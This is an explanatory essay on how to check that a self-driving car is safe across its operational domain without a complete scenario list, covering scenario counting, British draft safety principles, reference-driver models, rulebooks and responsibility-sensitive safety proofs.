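# Checking That a Self-Driving Car Is Safe in General, Without a Complete List of Scenarios

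## What lies between curiosity and a fixed list of tests

A self-driving car makes journeys without a human driver. The hardware and software that perform the whole driving task are called its automated driving system. Makers build each system only for particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day, which engineers call its operational design domain. For example, a robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city at up to 80 km/h, day or night, but not in snow. Robotaxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has passed 200 million miles with the car doing all the driving, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

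People who approve, insure or ride in a self-driving car may mean different things when they ask whether it is safe. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) placed questions about the safety of self-driving cars on a spectrum. It runs from general curiosity about how the cars make decisions to checking a specific list of scenarios, such as the sets of sensor inputs that make a car leave the road by 10 cm. In between, someone might want to check a general property such as safe urban driving "without an exhaustive list of scenarios and safety criteria". They described this spectrum in only a few sentences, as a hypothesis about why some tasks call for different explanations than others.

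Curiosity is the easiest of these to satisfy. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) showed 17 people videos of drives, told them that the car was driving itself, and let them question it by chat while a researcher typed the replies. The participants asked more than 300 questions, about 23% of which concerned what such a car can do and how it works, such as whether dense traffic makes driving harder for it. A good answer to such a question informs the passenger without requiring the car to pass a test.

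The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, contains a fixed list of tests. On urban and rural roads, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the system must reduce the speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. Each entry pairs a scenario, which is a described course of events on the road, with a safety criterion, which is the rule or threshold that determines whether the driving counts as safe. In the first case, the scenario is a visible pedestrian crossing at walking pace, and the criterion is that no collision occurs. An inspector can stage the scenario on a track and record the result.

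A general property is a statement about how the car behaves across its whole operational design domain. One example is the claim that a car drives safely around people crossing the road anywhere in the city it serves. This covers a pedestrian walking across in plain view, a child who steps out from behind a parked van, and a man who turns back halfway for a dropped glove. Anyone checking the claim lacks some of the scenarios it covers and some of the criteria for judging them. For example, the car might stop for a woman who is only waiting for a bus, forcing the van behind to brake hard, or it might pass half a metre behind someone at 40 km/h. Nobody gets hurt in either case, and a criterion about collisions doesn't settle whether the driving was safe.

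Practitioners describe the same two gaps. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed one testing expert at each of nine companies in six countries. None reported an established method for telling when scenario coverage is sufficient, and they had no generally effective answer to what counts as "safe enough". The sample is small, and the researchers found seven of the nine experts through their own contacts, but if a settled method existed, at least one of the nine would probably have mentioned it.

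### Uncertainty and incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim traced the difficulty to what they called incompleteness in the formulation of a problem, which they distinguished from uncertainty. Their example of uncertainty is an estimate of a missile's location that combines several measurements. The estimate may be off, but engineers can quantify the error and reason formally about it. Incompleteness means that the written problem leaves something out, which produces a bias of unknown size.

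If one sensor puts a pedestrian 21 metres away and another puts her 23 metres away, engineers can attach a margin of error to the distance and plan for the shorter figure. But if nobody collecting the training data or writing the tests thought of two people carrying a sofa across the street, no margin of error will reflect that omission, because engineers calculate the margin only from the kinds of case that someone included. Collecting more data of the same kind narrows the margin but does not fix the omission.

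On safety, Doshi-Velez and Kim held that a complete system for a complex task is almost never fully testable. Again, scenarios are missing because it may be infeasible to go through all possible inputs and outputs, and criteria are missing because people may be unable to flag every undesirable output even when they see it.

"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" describes explanation as a "popular fallback" when no one can list every scenario to test. A test needs a specific case and a correct answer for it, while an explanation gives a reason that can apply to other cases too. Suppose an engineer finds out that the car slows for pedestrians mainly because of the painted stripes on the road. She can conclude that it may fail to slow where there are no stripes, even if no test list includes an unmarked crossing. This works only if the explanation accurately reflects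 how the system works and the person reading it notices the flaw. Researchers have to test on people whether readers notice such flaws.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that two kinds of system do not need explaining: those whose errors have no significant consequences, and those that people have studied and used for long enough to trust despite their imperfections. Their examples included aircraft collision avoidance. On their account, explanation is one remedy for incompleteness, and a long record in real use may make it unnecessary.

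### How a self-driving car drives

What there is to explain depends on how the car works. For two decades the usual design was a chain of separate stages, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) calls the modular pipeline. In the sensing stage, cameras pick up colours and signs, lidar measures shapes and distances with laser light, and radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog. The car also works out its own position, often using a detailed map. A perception stage turns the raw data into objects, such as a pedestrian at the kerb 22 metres ahead, walking towards the road. A prediction stage forecasts where she will be over the next several seconds. A planning stage chooses a path and speed that take the forecast into account, and a control stage turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

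The stages make faults easier to locate. If the car did not slow down for a pedestrian, engineers can check whether the perception stage missed her or the prediction stage forecast that she would wait at the kerb.

An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain with one trained network, which turns sensor data into a planned path or directly into steering and acceleration. Engineers train the whole network together, using errors in the final driving to adjust every part. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two phases. First the model learns to copy competent human drivers, which makes it good at ordinary driving but weak in rare situations, where it has few examples. Engineers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards desired outcomes such as wider safety margins, and concentrate on rare or simulated events. If training has gone well, the car slows down for a person at the kerb without anyone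 having written that rule, but there may be no single place in the network where an engineer can check that the car has detected a pedestrian 22 metres away.

In practice, the label "end-to-end" covers a range of designs. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term overloaded, since many of these systems keep an internal structure and are end-to-end only in that their training centres on the final driving behaviour. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design. The company trains its model as a whole, but the model also produces explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks each path it proposes. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further towards a single network, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). A Waymo vice president told Axios that pure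 end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo argues for also favour Waymo, given its head start, and regarded the debate as open. Waymo's and Tesla's designs may differ less than the rivalry suggests, as Understanding AI argues in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

Failed tests are also harder to act on when they involve learned components. In ordinary software, a programmer can trace a failure to a faulty line of code and repair it. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that a network that misses an obstacle cannot be repaired this way, because its behaviour comes from many parameters whose individual meanings nobody knows. In his view, some failures will always remain, so only statistics over many tests can show how good the system is.

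### Why nobody can finish the list

One entry in a list of scenarios can cover many different events. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes three levels of description. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car". A logical scenario adds variables with ranges, such as a walking speed between 2 and 8 km/h and a car speed between 20 and 60 km/h. A concrete scenario fixes every value, and only a concrete scenario can be run as a test.

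Suppose that 20 features describe a street scene: the pedestrian's speed, her distance, her clothing, the light, the wet or dry road, the parked cars and so on. Allow each feature only five values. The number of combinations is

5²⁰ = 95,367,431,640,625,

or about 95 trillion. A simulator that ran 1,000 of them every second would need some 3,000 years. One more feature with five values would make it 15,000 years.

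Five values per feature is also coarse, and the count treats the scene as a snapshot. The order of events matters too, and ten events can occur in 3,628,800 orders. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) gives a rural-road example in which the number of possibilities grows factorially, and concludes that writing them all out as one logical scenario is practically impossible.

A thousand times as many simulators would cut the 3,000 years to three, and a determined company might pay for that. But somebody chose the 20 features, and more simulators would not fix an omission. If what the pedestrian is carrying is not among the features, all 95 trillion tests can pass without covering the two people with the sofa. DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), a methodological paper from the French transport ministry, offers some direct evidence that lists leave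 things out. It reports on a one-day seminar at which officials and technical organisations drew up their own lists of scenarios, which went beyond the existing ones.

Testers can cut down the number of tests with combinatorial testing, which *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes as a cornerstone technique. They cover every combination of values for any two features, or any three, rather than for all 20. If each feature has five values, there are 4,750 pairs of values. A single test contains 190 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. Testers are assuming that most faults appear when just a few features combine.

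That is a large saving, but somebody still picked the features. Wiesbrock also objects that tests selected in this way do not reflect how often things happen. He imagines a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs correctly measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who reverses the proportions correctly measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. In the same way, the share of pedestrian tests that a car passes depends on how many children, dark coats and wet evenings the tester includes, and it applies to a city only if the mix matches that city.

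### What a list is still good for

Lists are still useful. A fixed test is repeatable, so engineers can run it on different cars, and on every new version of the software to see whether something that used to work has broken. A list also records what people have learned from past crashes. The American road safety agency NHTSA, for example, based its roughly 50 scenarios on the situations that typically precede accidents in the United States.

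DGITM argues that responding safely to every scenario on an official list would not prove that a car is safe, and that treating it as proof would shift responsibility for choosing scenarios from the manufacturer to the regulator. But if the manufacturer has overlooked a listed scenario within the car's domain, the regulator has good reason to suspect that it has overlooked others. I find this argument convincing.

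The EU rules similarly list some scenarios and require manufacturers to generate others to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations in their domain.

Even in a car park, a fixed list of tests is not enough. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added tests for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. In one test, the tester places a small object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve on a ramp. The approval authority may still require additional scenarios, and it sets the pass and fail criteria. For driving in general, the UN drafts presented the same month rely more on safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) and on monitoring in service than on strict tests, according to session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

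### Four kinds of evidence

Even without a finished list, four kinds of evidence can support the claim about people crossing the road. One is mathematical proof, in which an engineer states assumptions, such as how fast pedestrians move and how hard the car can brake, and shows that a car which keeps to certain speeds and distances will not cause a collision as long as those assumptions hold.

A tester can use a sample of simulated scenarios instead of a complete list. The tester simulates many crossings, in proportions meant to match the city's streets, and uses the results to estimate how often the car would hit someone.

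Researchers can inspect the model to learn why the car drives as it does. For example, they examine what the network responds to when the car slows for a pedestrian, and whether that cue would still be present in other places and other light. This approach is the closest to what Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind.

Finally, analysts can count crashes with pedestrians over millions of miles on the road and compare the rate with that of human drivers on similar streets. Companies already combine several sources of evidence. The experts Song and colleagues interviewed use simulation for dangerous scenarios and for running many scenarios, test tracks for checking real sensors and brakes, and public roads for situations the simulator may not contain.

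## Stating the property precisely enough to check

Proofs, simulations, inspections and crash counts can only support a claim that is precise enough to check, and "safe urban driving" is too vague. Two engineers could agree on every fact about a car and still disagree about whether it drives safely. A narrower claim is that the car's driving does not injure people crossing the streets where it is permitted to operate. A tester would still have to decide what counts as an injury, when the car's driving is the cause, and whether "does not" means never. The answers depend on the standard of safety behind the claim.

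### Risk that society accepts

Vehicle engineers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) consider a level of risk reasonable if society accepts it. They regard some incidents as inevitable because cars drive in an "open context", an environment too complex, unpredictable or changeable to specify fully at design time. A manufacturer can therefore meet this definition without having foreseen the two people carrying a sofa across the street, but it has to show that the risk from everything it did not foresee is acceptably small.

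The definition's main attraction is that it covers every kind of harm and every street in the domain, but it sets no threshold for acceptable risk. Loba and colleagues call safety an "open signifier", a word that different people use with different meanings, so a manufacturer and a regulator can both use it sincerely and mean different levels of risk. No single measurement can show that a car is safe, either. The manufacturer needs an argument that covers what could go wrong, how much risk remains and why people should accept it.

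### Three comparisons with human drivers

Comparing an automated vehicle with human drivers gives a threshold for safety. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend changes to the law, consulted on three such thresholds before their joint report of January 2022. The vehicle might have to be safer overall than the average human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

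The average driver is the easiest of these to measure, since analysts can compare crash rates. The commissions said the least anyone would accept was a "positive risk balance", meaning fewer deaths and injuries overall than human drivers cause. Nobody in their project argued that the economic or social benefits would justify more injuries. Even a small improvement saves lives, and later versions of the software may save more. Some respondents wanted a fixed margin, with suggestions from 5% to 75%.

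But the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving. The commissions pointed out that if self-driving cars only had to match the average, occasional collisions of the kind drunk drivers cause would be accepted. The average also depends on which drivers it includes. The commissions wanted a comparison with British drivers, because death rates in some American states and EU countries are more than four times higher than in Britain.

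Only five respondents preferred the standard about fault accidents. They thought it was easier to quantify than careful driving and more demanding than average driving. One of them, CertiCAV, thought the standard might need some compromise to be technically achievable, such as defining fault by technical rules that a machine can verify instead of existing law.

The standard of a careful and competent driver appealed to respondents who thought the public would expect more than a slight improvement on the average driver. It excludes drunk and distracted drivers, and it is already the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. However, ordinary traffic statistics don't provide a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but the statistics don't count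 the miles that sober, attentive drivers cover. Someone therefore has to judge or model how a careful and competent driver would have driven.

### The British draft of June 2026

Britain's benchmark is the careful and competent human driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles and to consult it when they decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent drivers, and for better road safety overall. The draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened on 17 June, set the standard at equal safety.

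Many people wanted a higher standard than careful and competent driving. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they thought it too low and others because they doubted that cars could meet it. The Department argues against a higher standard because nobody has defined one. When asked to describe driving that was better than careful and competent, respondents mostly listed the same behaviours again. A higher standard could also delay deployment and add demands beyond those of the planned UN regulation, which uses the careful and competent driver too. However, the Department also cites research by DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

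The meaning of "careful and competent" has been unsettled for some time. In Hansard's *Automated Vehicles Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2024), an MP doubted that automated vehicles could recognise a blind pedestrian and anticipate her movements. The minister agreed that they probably could not yet, and said detailed consultation would settle what the standard meant. Two years later, the Department reported that its call for evidence had produced no clear definition.

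Instead of a definition, the Department offers behaviours. Most respondents described a careful driver by what she does, such as spotting hazards early, and so did members of the public in six workshops. Behaviours also have a practical advantage, because an examiner can observe them before the car goes into service. The draft has ten principles, under which a self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide to using British roads;
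2. keep control of the vehicle at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt its driving to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions clearly;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
8. interact safely with emergency services;
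9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. take account of the territory where it operates, so that any comparison with human drivers uses similar places and British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

Ministers left explainability to other parts of the regulatory regime.

The Department expects cars that show these behaviours to be, collectively, as safe as careful and competent drivers. The whole approach depends on this inference, but the Department presents no data for it. Driving tests work for people partly because someone who brakes properly for one pedestrian will usually brake for the next, whatever the pedestrian is wearing or carrying. There is less reason to assume this consistency in a trained network. An examiner who watches a car yield correctly 50 times has learned something about those 50 encounters, and needs a further argument to conclude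 that the car will yield correctly in the rest of the city.

The wording is also vague. Under the seventh principle, the car should be "considerate" around pedestrians, but the principle gives no distance or speed. Two examiners could both cite it and still disagree about the car that passes half a metre behind someone at 40 km/h. The first principle doesn't help much, since the Highway Code is meant for people. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) quotes the Code's advice on returning to the left after overtaking: "as soon as you can but do not cut in". A human driver understands that, but a programmer has to choose a number of metres.

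### Why the draft contains no number

A respondent and a workshop participant suggested a numerical standard, such as x% fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance matching the safest y% of them. The Department declined, mainly because of the evidence a number would require. Deployments in Britain will be too small, in the short to medium term, to show with statistical significance whether a car meets the standard. Human crash rates vary between types of road, and problems at some police forces have made local collision records unreliable. Crash figures also arrive late, so a minister deciding whether to authorise a car cannot know what its crash record will be.

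The Law Commissions had reached a similar view about the period before deployment. They cited a calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that automated cars causing 20% fewer deaths than the American average would have to cover 8.8 billion miles to demonstrate the improvement at the 95% confidence level. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA told them that nobody has ever been able to compare a new transport system's accident rate with the old one's before the new one was in wide use, and gave railways and canals as an example.

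These are good reasons not to require a number before deployment, but weaker reasons for having no number at all. The commissions wanted a "measurable base line" and expected it to matter most after deployment, when crashes can be counted. For that stage, the draft adds nothing measurable to the Act's two general aims, although ministers must report on the fleet's performance every year. If pedestrian injuries fell by 3%, a reader of the draft could not tell whether the cars had met the standard.

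Several consultation responses asked for more precision. CIHT (2026), the professional body for highways and transportation, wants automated vehicles to measurably reduce deaths and serious injuries, and to explicitly prioritise pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft as a foundation but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. ITS UK represents the transport technology industry, so the request for precision comes from industry as well as from people who want to slow the cars' deployment.

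The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the Department for Transport's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), and the government does not appear to have published a response by early December. MPs debated the rules on 25 November, when the minister Justin Madders confirmed that monitoring would continue once the vehicles are on the road (Salisbury, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, 2026). The Institute of the Motor Industry objected that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the cars. That gap matters for pedestrians because a camera refitted one degree out of line misplaces someone 20 metres away by about 35 cm. The final statement should go before Parliament in 2027, according to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated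 vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026). An earlier answer to Parliament, *Driverless Vehicles* (Lightwood, 2025), put full implementation of the Act in the second half of 2027.

### Making the careful driver concrete

One way to define the careful driver is to borrow from driving tests and examiner training. The British agencies responsible for driving tests and vehicle approval have adapted the framework that examiners use to assess people. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority's benchmark is a driver good enough to enter examiner training. Cycling UK proposed to the Law Commissions that a car should never drive in a way for which a learner would lose points in a driving test.

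Engineers can also define the careful driver with a reference-driver model, a simulated human with fixed abilities. They take a dangerous encounter, put the simulated driver in the car's place at the same speed and distance, and compute when the driver would notice the danger and start to brake, and how hard. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the automated car should have avoided it too. Waymo's version represents an unimpaired driver who always watches the developing danger but still needs a human's time to react.

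Suppose a child steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. If the model takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car travels 11.1 metres before braking and 8.8 metres while braking, so it stops after 19.9 metres, just short of the child. If the model takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 16.7 metres before braking and hits the child at about 32 km/h. The standard therefore depends largely on the chosen reaction time, since adding half a second makes this collision count as unavoidable.

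The model also starts from the car's actual speed. A careful person might have slowed to 30 km/h beside the parked van, and from that speed even a driver with the slower reaction time would stop within 17.5 metres. A model of reactions alone leaves out this kind of care, which is explicitly part of the third British principle. The Department for Transport mentions one operator's comparison with an "ideal human driver" who is never distracted or tired, but says only that such a driver may resemble a careful and competent driver under some definitions.

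### Ranking the rules

Safety could also be defined without comparing the car to people, by requiring it to obey rules. Sample rules in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) include staying in lane at all times, keeping clear of pedestrians at all times and reaching the goal. If a truck is double-parked in the car's lane, with a solid line beside it, the car can't follow all three rules, because it has to cross the line or wait until the truck's driver comes back.

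In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) deal with such conflicts by ranking the rules. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and used the method on its cars. Each rule is a function *r* that gives every possible course of events *x* a score *r(x)* of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. For a speed limit, the score might be the time spent above it. For collisions with people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid hitting someone will still brake as hard as it can.

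A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with an order of priority. Course *x* is at least as good as course *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, *x* violates some higher-ranking rule less. Better compliance with lower-ranking rules therefore cannot make up for a worse violation of a higher-ranking one.

Suppose the opposite lane is clear and a woman is starting to cross the road in front of the truck. The rules, from highest to lowest priority, are to avoid harming people, to keep a set distance from them, to avoid staying blocked, and to stay on one's own side of a solid line. The scores below are simplified to 0 for compliance and 1 for violation.

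| Plan | Harm to people | Distance from people | Staying blocked | Solid line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait until the truck leaves | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pass at once, close to the woman | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass after she has crossed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third plan ranks highest because it breaks the rule about the line but satisfies the higher rule against staying blocked, which waiting for the truck would break. If the designer swaps those two rules, the car waits behind the truck. If she leaves them unranked, neither plan is better and engineers may choose either. Censi and colleagues deliberately allow rules to be left unranked, since a specification need not settle details that nobody cares about.

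Rulebooks suit checking because software can score every recorded drive, without waiting for a crash. They also make disagreements about priorities explicit. Censi and colleagues describe a car that must either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook counts collisions that are the car's fault as worse than those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. In a related experiment with an unavoidable collision, the car planned a different path when the rulebook treated both kinds of collision alike. The words "through its own driving" in the claim about people crossing reflect the same judgement, because they give less weight to hitting someone who ran out without looking. Censi and colleagues think that, ideally, national regulations would set such priorities after public debate.

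But a perfect score means only that the car obeyed the rulebook. Showing that obeying it keeps people from being hurt takes separate evidence. The score also depends on knowing where everyone was. If the car's sensors missed the woman and its log is the only record, the software will score the distance violation as zero and count the drive as a success.

### From a principle to a number

The seventh British principle, on interacting safely with all road users, is the natural starting point for the claim about people crossing. Restricting the principle to injuries gives an analyst something to count, but it excludes near misses and people who no longer cross at a certain corner because the cars frighten them.

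The property then needs a threshold for what counts as an injury. If only injuries in police reports count, the analyst can compare the car with human drivers using the same kind of records, but will miss bruises that nobody reports. Counting every contact between the car and a person would include those bruises, but the analyst would have little human data to compare with, since human drivers seldom report a light touch.

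One way to test whether the car caused a collision "through its own driving" is to compare it with a model of a reference driver. The collision counts against the car if an attentive driver with a one-second reaction time would have avoided it. Under this test, hitting a child whom no human could have seen in the dark doesn't count against the car, even if its lidar detected her in time to stop. A collision also doesn't count if the car approached too fast for the reference driver to avoid it, unless the model has that driver slow down in advance.

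"Does not" cannot mean never, because no finite record can show that an event will never happen, and the Department considers zero collisions unrealistic. So the claim becomes a rate. Using an arbitrary figure, it might read: on the mapped streets, at up to 50 km/h and not in snow, fewer than one police-reported injury to a person crossing occurs per 10 million km, counting only collisions that the reference driver would have avoided. Two analysts with the same data should now reach nearly the same answer, but the claim allows some injuries. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart accepted this for their own scheme. They thought that a regulator should learn from every incident but should not withdraw authorisation for one within the tolerance, unless the evidence suggested repeats that would breach the overall standard.

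Establishing such a rate takes a great deal of driving, so engineers also want a proxy, a substitute they can measure in every encounter. One example is the share of encounters in which the car passes within 1.5 metres of a person at more than 20 km/h. This measure gives results within days, but its connection with injuries is an assumption that needs separate evidence.

A car can also meet that criterion by being too cautious. If it stops whenever anybody stands near the kerb, it never passes close to a person at speed, but it holds up the traffic behind it. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) describes a test car stuck in the middle of a one-way London street, apparently because it could not determine whether a parking car was in its way. Wolmar is a long-standing sceptic, and this is one anecdote about a car with a safety driver. But the London Assembly Transport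 Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) also reports evidence that hesitant vehicles and unexpected manoeuvres create risk. The remedy is to measure progress and effects on other traffic as well as distance to pedestrians, which again raises the question of how to rank the three.

### Averages that hide harm

The injury rate for all pedestrians can fall while the risk to some of them rises. In a hypothetical city, human drivers injure 1,000 people a year as they cross the road, 20 of them blind or partially sighted. Automated cars then replace the human drivers. Injuries among blind and partially sighted people double, from 20 to 40, while injuries among everyone else halve, from 980 to 490. The total falls by 47%, to 530, so the cars meet the criterion above.

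Transport for London told the Law Commissions that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured in the city in 2019, compared with 575 car occupants. A London average would therefore give considerable weight to people outside cars, but much less to a small group among them. The sixth British principle rules out a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. People could still disagree about what increase would be proportionate, and whether blind pedestrians count as their own group or as part of a larger one.

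An analyst could require a separate rate for each group. That is a better claim, but it needs more evidence because each group accounts for only a small part of the driving. A year of data might be enough to show that a fleet injures fewer pedestrians in total, but showing the same for blind pedestrians might take many more years.

### Narrowing the domain

When the evidence doesn't support the safety claim, a company can narrow the operational design domain until it does. With a one-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 13 metres from 30 km/h. If the company permits only streets where the car drives at 30 km/h or less, its sensors need to detect a person crossing from less than half as far away. Excluding darkness and heavy rain removes other conditions in which the car might miss the person. A narrower domain also means that simulations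 have to cover fewer kinds of street and a proof needs fewer assumptions.

The claim then covers fewer of the journeys people want to make. A car confined to quiet streets in daylight cannot take a nurse home from a late shift, and its record provides no direct evidence of how safely it would drive on the main road she would use. The same limit applies between cities. The London Assembly Transport Committee remains unconvinced that safety results from American cities will apply to London's roads.

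A narrow domain also needs a boundary that the car can recognise. If the domain excludes heavy rain and a storm starts halfway through a journey, the car must notice that it is about to leave the domain and respond safely, perhaps by pulling over. The ninth British principle calls for a strategy for doing this. A company that leaves the minutes around this transition out of its safety claim can report a clean record inside the domain while passengers and pedestrians are still at risk at its edge.

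## Proving part of the property from stated assumptions

A proof can cover every situation of a certain kind without anyone listing them. Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². From a speed of *v* metres per second, it stops within 0.5*v* + *v*²/12 metres, so it will not hit a stationary obstacle if it always keeps at least that distance from it. This holds for infinitely many speeds and distances. If the obstacle is a person, it also holds whatever they are wearing or carrying, because the calculation uses only speed and distance, not the 20 features that produced 95 trillion scenarios.

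Instead of listing scenarios, the engineer assumes that the car detects the obstacle in time, that the brakes slow the car at 6 m/s², and that the obstacle stays where it is. The two people carrying a sofa no longer need their own entry in a list, but the proof doesn't apply to them if the cameras miss them or if they walk towards the car.

### The safe distance behind another car

Most obstacles in traffic move, and drivers make mistakes. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed formulas that account for this, called responsibility-sensitive safety. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and wanted a proof because they thought road testing alone could not show that a car is safe. They estimated that showing a car causes a thousand times fewer deaths than human drivers would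 take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" aims for a car that never causes a crash. It does not promise that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other cars, cannot stop one of them from swerving into it, and a car that avoided every such position could not drive on public roads. The paper starts from the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care not to harm others, and reduces it to five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. It then turns these rules into formulas.

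For the first rule, they imagined the worst moment to be following another car. The front car brakes as hard as it ever will. The rear car takes time to respond, may even be speeding up meanwhile, and then brakes only as hard as it has to. The gap was safe if the rear car still stops without touching the front one. The minimum safe gap *d* is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

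where

- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* the speed of the front car;
- *t* is the rear car's response time;
- *a* is the rear car's highest possible acceleration during that time;
- *b* is the weakest braking the rear car may use afterwards;
- *B* is the strongest braking the front car may use.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping, and the rear car can use that stretch of road too. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

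In this example, two cars are both travelling at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, while the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s², the gap has to be at least 7.0 + 0.4 + 29.6 − 12.1 = 24.9 metres. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

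| Assumption | Minimum gap at 50 km/h |
| --- | --- |
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | 25 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead | 15 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 27 m |
| Response takes 0.7 s instead of 0.5 s | 30 m |
| Front car may stop dead | 37 m |

The guarantee therefore depends on the assumed numbers. If the engineer assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² but it brakes at 10 m/s², a car following at the approved 25 metres can hit it at about 16 km/h without having broken any rule. The response time is harder to control when part of the computing happens outside the car, a case that *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) examines.

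Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged this dependence. Assuming a high value for the front car's braking covers more real events, but it makes the self-driving car so defensive that it obstructs traffic. They argued that regulators should set the values, since the values determine what a driver may assume about everyone else.

### From one safe gap to a whole journey

The formula applies to a single moment. To cover a journey, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added an instruction, the proper response, for when the gap becomes too short. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. It must then brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

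They proved by induction that a car which follows this instruction never hits the car in front. An induction shows that something is true at the start and that every step keeps it true:

1. Before the car moves, it has hit nothing, and it may set off only when the gap is safe.
2. While the gap stays safe there is no collision, because the gap has to become unsafe before the cars can touch.
3. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision, since that is how the formula defines it.
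4. The proper response ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, and the argument starts again from there.

The argument works for a journey of any length, provided that the front car keeps within its assumed braking limit and doesn't reverse.

Sideways movement has its own safe distance. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so a car overtaking in the next lane is not dangerous merely because it is alongside. If it then drifts into the other car's lane, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so the proper response is to stop drifting.

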